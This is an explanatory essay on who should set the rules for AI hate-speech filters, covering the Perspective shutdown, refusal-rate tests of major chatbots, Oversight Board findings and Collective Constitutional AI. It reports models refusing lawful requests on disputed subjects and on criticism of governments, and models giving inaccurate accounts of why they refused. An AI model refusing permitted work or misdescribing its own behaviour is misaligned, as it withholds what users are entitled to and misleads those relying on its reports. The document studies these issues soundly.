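Jigsaw will shut down Perspective on 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* explains that demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen, and that Jigsaw won't help users move to another. After the shutdown, nobody outside the company will be able to check an old experiment that used Perspective by rerunning it. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, and they want Jigsaw to release the models and the labelling instructions. Meta set a precedent in 2022 when it handed Dynabench, its platform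 for testing models, to the nonprofit MLCommons instead of closing it.

The damage is unusually well documented partly because Jigsaw was unusually open and published tests of bias in its own classifier, Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues warn against concluding that Perspective was worse than tools that nobody can inspect. They have similar worries about the alternatives. OpenAI's moderation service also depends on one company, which can change the classifier behind it. With guard models that accept a written policy, whoever writes the policy defines hate speech, and these policy writers seldom keep a careful record of versions either.

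### Leaving it to developers

The best argument for letting developers decide is that they can act quickly and are responsible for the product. xAI withdrew the instructions behind Grok's antisemitic posts after 16 hours, far faster than any parliament could have. Developers can also tailor the rules to the product, and a customer who dislikes one company's rules can try another's.

Free-expression groups object that a few companies set the limits of debate for hundreds of millions of people, under rules too vague to follow. In mid-2025, The Future of Free Speech checked the published rules of eight companies against Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It looked at whether each company's hate speech rules stated which groups they protect, why they restrict content, what kinds of content they cover, and which users or contexts they exempt.

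Only Mistral listed the protected groups precisely enough to pass. Anthropic, Meta and Mistral got credit for describing the kinds of content they prohibit. No company gave a clear reason for its restrictions or a clear exemption for work such as journalism. xAI had no hate speech rule to assess and got the highest marks for its terms and policies overall, so a company can evidently do well on this part of the review by writing fewer rules.

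Between 26 August and 10 September 2025, the think tank also tested the models by sending each one the same 64 requests on lawful but disputed subjects, such as transgender athletes and reparations for slavery. Of these, 24 asked for the arguments behind a view and 40 asked for a Facebook post promoting one. An answer that contradicted the request counted as a refusal, but one that fulfilled it and added counterarguments did not. The last column of the table shows the think tank's overall score, which also covers factors such as openness about training and support for different languages.

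| Model | Arguments provided | Facebook posts written | All requests accepted | Overall free-speech score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| Llama 4 | 100% | 93% | 95% | 58% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 85% | 91% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 68% | 80% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 58% | 73% | 59% |
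| Qwen3-235B | 75% | 40% | 53% | 22% |

Defenders of the companies can reply that refusals are falling without anyone forcing the companies to change. In a smaller test in February 2024, Google's model accepted 46% of requests and Anthropic's accepted 36%. By 2025 both figures had roughly doubled, while OpenAI's had risen from 71% to 80%. The set of requests changed between the tests, so the comparison is only approximate.

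These results are better evidence about the models' general caution than about hate speech filters. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt, who ran the 2024 test, acknowledged that rules on other subjects may have caused some refusals. The 2025 test used developer services, where Gemini's adjustable hate speech filter is off by default. The think tank submitted each request only once, in English, and its staff chose the subjects.

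The freedom to switch products is also limited. The Ruritanian student might be using a chatbot that a school chose, and wouldn't know which competitor's filter allows quotations.

### Legislatures and courts

Legislators and courts have a strong claim to decide what a filter blocks, particularly on threats and incitement, where a mistake can lead to deaths or send somebody to prison. Legislators answer to voters, their rules apply to every company, and courts have to hear both sides and give reasons.

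The main objection is that governments also want to silence their critics. In the 2025 test, only DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models refused to provide arguments, and they did so only on subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre and Taiwan.

The effect may extend beyond a government's own territory. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Board, a body of experts that reviews Meta's decisions about posts, asked the models for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. On average the models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of those about countries that restrict it. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, where people can lawfully criticise all of these governments.

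Models may have picked up the pattern from their training data, or developers may have introduced it deliberately. The Board used only a small number of prompts and doesn't claim to have measured any particular model's behaviour conclusively. Meta funds the Board, as Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* points out. The Board tested one of Meta's models, but says the company had no part in the research.

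Supporters of legislation can answer that human rights law already limits what governments may restrict. Under Article 19, a restriction must have a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim, and must be necessary and proportionate. This answer works where courts are independent enough to enforce those limits. Even there, the law would leave open most decisions about what a filter should block, because most of the text that vendors treat as hateful is legal. For example, a court is unlikely to rule on whether a homework assistant may write that Ruritanians are always late.

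### Adjustable rules for deployers and users

If people can't agree on one rule, they could each choose their own. A school might block slurs even in quotations, while a museum of propaganda might allow them. Classifiers that read a written policy make this easy, because the deployer only has to edit a document. The approach has some experimental support. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, Patel, Mehta and Blackburn gave eight downloadable models a written definition as their policy. A prompt designed to guide the models through the definition improved the performance of all eight.

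Hate speech often harms people who do not choose the filter's settings. A landlord who wanted to turn Ruritanians away could switch the filter off and have the model write a notice saying so, and the people reading the notice would have no say in the setting. Similarly, an employer may pick a setting that suits management but not the staff who use the chatbot.

One reply is to make only part of the rule adjustable. The vendor could block threats and calls for violence in every deployment, and let the deployer decide how to treat insults, stereotypes and quotations. The deployer could pass some of these choices on to the user. This would help the student and the novelist without making the filter useless against serious abuse. It would also narrow the original disagreement, though somebody would still have to decide what goes into the fixed part.

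Deployers who can adjust the rules should also keep records of them. If a deployer rewrites the policy every month and keeps no old versions, nobody can later tell which rule blocked the student's speech. Saving a dated copy of the policy with each decision would solve this with almost no extra work.

### The people whom hate speech targets

Members of a targeted group are more likely to recognise a coded insult. They may also receive the abuse that a filter misses and lose the harmless answers that it blocks. ECNL (2025), a European organisation that works on the law for civil society groups, points out that UN and OECD guidelines for business already call on companies to involve the people their products affect.

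Some of the organisations that speak for such groups want stricter filtering. In March 2025 the ADL put 8,600 queries to each of four models, asking how far they agreed with statements about Jews and Israel. According to its press release, the ADL concluded that the industry needs better safeguards, and Daniel Kelley, who headed its technology centre, called on companies to improve their training data and moderation policies. After the ADL later tested six chatbots, Kelley said in JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem* that social media companies had acted too late on antisemitism, after "the horse had left the barn". In his view, AI companies still have time to avoid the same mistake.

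CyberWell, which monitors antisemitism on social media, puts more weight on understanding context. In a submission about moderation by language models, CyberWell (2026) describes posts whose hateful meaning depends on symbols, allusions or a joking tone. Its founder, Tal-Or Cohen Montemayor, told The Jerusalem Post (*CyberWell publishes guidelines to ensure AI safety standards, combat hate*) that AI lets platforms move "beyond slur lists toward context-based decisions", but that they need expert help to do so. CyberWell also warns that people attach humorous or educational disclaimers to hateful posts. An exception for anything labelled educational would therefore protect some propaganda along with the student's speech.

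Critics of this approach ask who speaks for a group, since nobody elects an advocacy organisation and members of the same group often disagree. A large community with a well-funded organisation may also get better protection than a small one. Definitions can also cover political speech. The ADL's March 2025 study covered anti-Israel bias as well as antisemitism, whereas the UN's definition of hate speech excludes criticism of states. A filter built on the ADL's broader standard could block arguments about a war.

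However, the same study also faulted models for refusing questions about Israel more often than questions on other subjects, according to The Algemeiner's *AI Language Models Promote Antisemitism and Anti-Israel Bias, ADL Warns*, so the ADL does not simply want more refusals. Its aims overlap with those of free-expression groups more than the rhetoric suggests. The two sides' rankings differ sharply on Grok, which came first in The Future of Free Speech's and last of six in the ADL's. But Claude did well in both, coming first in the ADL's and third of eight in the other, so a model can discuss disputed subjects fairly freely and still be good at rebutting antisemitism.

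Hartmann and colleagues partly address the problem of representation by proposing that affected communities help define what a classifier measures and that developers record disagreement within and between those communities instead of averaging it away. This gives each group influence without giving any organisation a veto, but the vendor still has to decide what to do when members of a group disagree.

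### Asking the public

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried letting ordinary people write the rules for a chatbot. They recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). Participants could vote on rules and propose their own, and they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, and irrelevant or offensive statements, which left 275.

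The researchers didn't just keep the most popular statements. Software sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and each statement received a score for "group-aware consensus":

consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose 95% of group A and 60% of group B support a rule. Its score is 0.95 × 0.60, or 0.57, which is below the cut-off of 0.723, so the rule fails. It fails even if group A contains 70% of the participants, in which case almost 85% of all participants support it. A rule with 90% support in one group and 85% in the other scores 0.77 and passes. The researchers chose the cut-off so that the public's list would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's own, which made the experiment convenient to run but doesn't otherwise justify the number.

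The result was a "constitution", a list of 75 principles for choosing between possible answers. Huang and colleagues trained one model with this list and an otherwise identical model with Anthropic's existing list. The two did about equally well in language and mathematics. The model trained with the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability, which the public's list specifically mentioned.

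Several of the public's principles oppose hatred, bigotry and hate speech, while another favours answers that go along with the conversation "without filter". The researchers left such conflicts for the model to resolve. They had also started the voting with two statements central to the dispute, one about protecting free speech even when content may be offensive and one about putting marginalised communities first, but neither is in the final list. The participants agreed that hate speech is bad, but the process didn't settle where hate speech begins or whether a chatbot may quote it. The researchers also made part of the decision themselves by removing hateful statements before the vote.

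*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, in which the principles that most participants chose would also govern people who disagreed. The consensus score partly answers this objection, since it protects groups that vote differently, but only if they are large enough for the software to find. If 1% of the participants were Ruritanian, there would be about ten of them. In a voting group of 400, they could lower the group's support for a rule by at most 2.5 percentage points. The researchers also couldn't check whether the sample matched the country's racial make-up, because the survey company didn't track race.

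The developers of Apertus, a Swiss language model, consulted the public after a charter had been drafted. *Apertus* (2025) describes the charter, which has 11 articles and was written with Swiss traditions such as direct democracy in mind. The developers surveyed Swiss residents to see whether they agreed with it, then used it to train the model on controversial subjects. Asking people to approve a draft is easier than asking them to write one, but the developer still chooses the questions.

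A newer idea is to have AI consult people. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), a chatbot interviews each participant and then tells them it will represent them. This could reach many more people than a meeting, but it depends on the chatbot representing them accurately, and in earlier experiments, language models were poor substitutes for labellers from particular groups.

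A public process for deciding what a hate speech filter blocks would probably be more useful if people voted on concrete cases, such as the student's quotation or the remark about lateness, rather than on general principles that nearly everyone supports. It would need extra places for members of targeted groups, because a random sample contains too few of them.

### Is a private chat like a public post?

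Most rules on hate speech cover what people say to an audience, but a chatbot's answer is usually seen only by the user who asked for it. The Future of Free Speech says it is uncertain how far human rights standards for public expression apply to such conversations, and considers restrictions especially worrying when they block lawful text a user has explicitly requested. If a novelist asks for a bigoted character's monologue and never publishes it, it is hard to identify anyone the text has harmed.

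On the other hand, the reader can be the target. A Ruritanian who asks a chatbot for help with a rental application and gets an insult about Ruritanians has suffered something like abuse, from a company's product rather than a stranger. People also use chatbots to write things for others to read. Moderators can still deal with hateful text if somebody posts it on their platform, but nobody moderates leaflets or private emails.

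Companies already seem to draw this distinction roughly. Claude Sonnet 4 provided arguments for every disputed view in the 2025 test but wrote only 58% of the Facebook posts. An output filter can't draw the distinction reliably because it can't detect what the user will do with a text, but its rules can vary by product. Grok's replies on X are public as soon as they appear, so the rules for posts fit them well. A private writing assistant for adults could be more permissive about text the user requested while remaining equally strict about unrequested insults. The Future of Free Speech also accepts strict controls in chatbots with a narrow purpose, such as customer service, where few people go to explore ideas.

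The user's age complicates this further. In May 2026 the Oversight Board asked for comments on how companies should govern chatbots for users aged 13 to 17 (*Governing Chatbots for 13*, 2026). Teenagers also have a right to information, so companies shouldn't simply block as much as possible.

### Notice, appeal and outside audit

Users need to know when a filter has applied a rule, whoever wrote it. The Oversight Board wants AI companies to give a clear and specific notice when law, company policy or government pressure has affected an answer. It also wants them to publish how they respond to governments' demands.

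Such a notice should come from the software around the filter, which can record the category, the score and the threshold. A language model's account of its own refusal is not reliable evidence of the cause. In the Oversight Board's test, some models produced replies describing a general policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote flyers criticising Donald Trump or King Charles. The student's message could read, "Our filter classed this answer as hate speech based on nationality. The problem may be a quotation." The first sentence needs only a category that specific, but the second would need a classifier that outputs reasons.

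An appeal would let a person correct the mistake, but the amount of review work depends heavily on the filter's accuracy. If the invented chatbot gives 10 million answers a day, the filter with a 0.1% false positive rate flags 10,899 of them. If users appealed against one flag in twenty, and each appeal took a reviewer two minutes, the company would need about 18 hours of work a day, or two to three full-time reviewers. With a false positive rate of 1%, it would need about 168 hours a day.

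Even a fast appeal would often come too late to help with the conversation in progress. Appeals would mainly help companies learn which rules go wrong. Companies would still have to check unflagged answers, because appeals do not uncover hate speech that a filter missed and the people who appeal are not a random sample. Reviewers would also have to read private conversations, which is easier to justify when the user has asked them to.

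Published error rates would help deployers choose a filter. Hartmann and colleagues want separate results for every language, a fixed version number for every classifier, and a statement of what the classifier measures and where that measurement stops being valid. They also want outside auditors to have access to the model, the training data and the labelling instructions, and developers to publish what they changed after each audit. Full disclosure could help people get round a filter, so companies have a good reason to show some material only to auditors, but this doesn't justify hiding the false positive rate for Bengali or for texts about Muslims.

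Openness also poses risks to other people, since information about labellers could identify members of small communities. Independent measurement needs years of funding, but research grants are usually short. Hartmann and colleagues don't estimate the cost, and they admit that their proposals mainly reflect researchers' priorities.

The Oversight Board is now working on similar questions for social media. After Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use advanced language models to moderate posts, the Board welcomed the possible benefits, such as better explanations for users, but called for independent oversight of the change. On 1 October it opened a consultation, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board is asking how these models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when a person should take over, how appeals should work, and how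 outsiders should test the systems. Meta has given the Board early, confidential access to its own system.

The consultation covers people's posts, not chatbots' answers. Its conclusions about testing and language coverage should carry over easily, since the same kind of model can filter both. Its conclusions about appeals may not, because someone whose post is removed can point to it and ask for it back, while a chatbot user may never have seen the text that the filter withheld.
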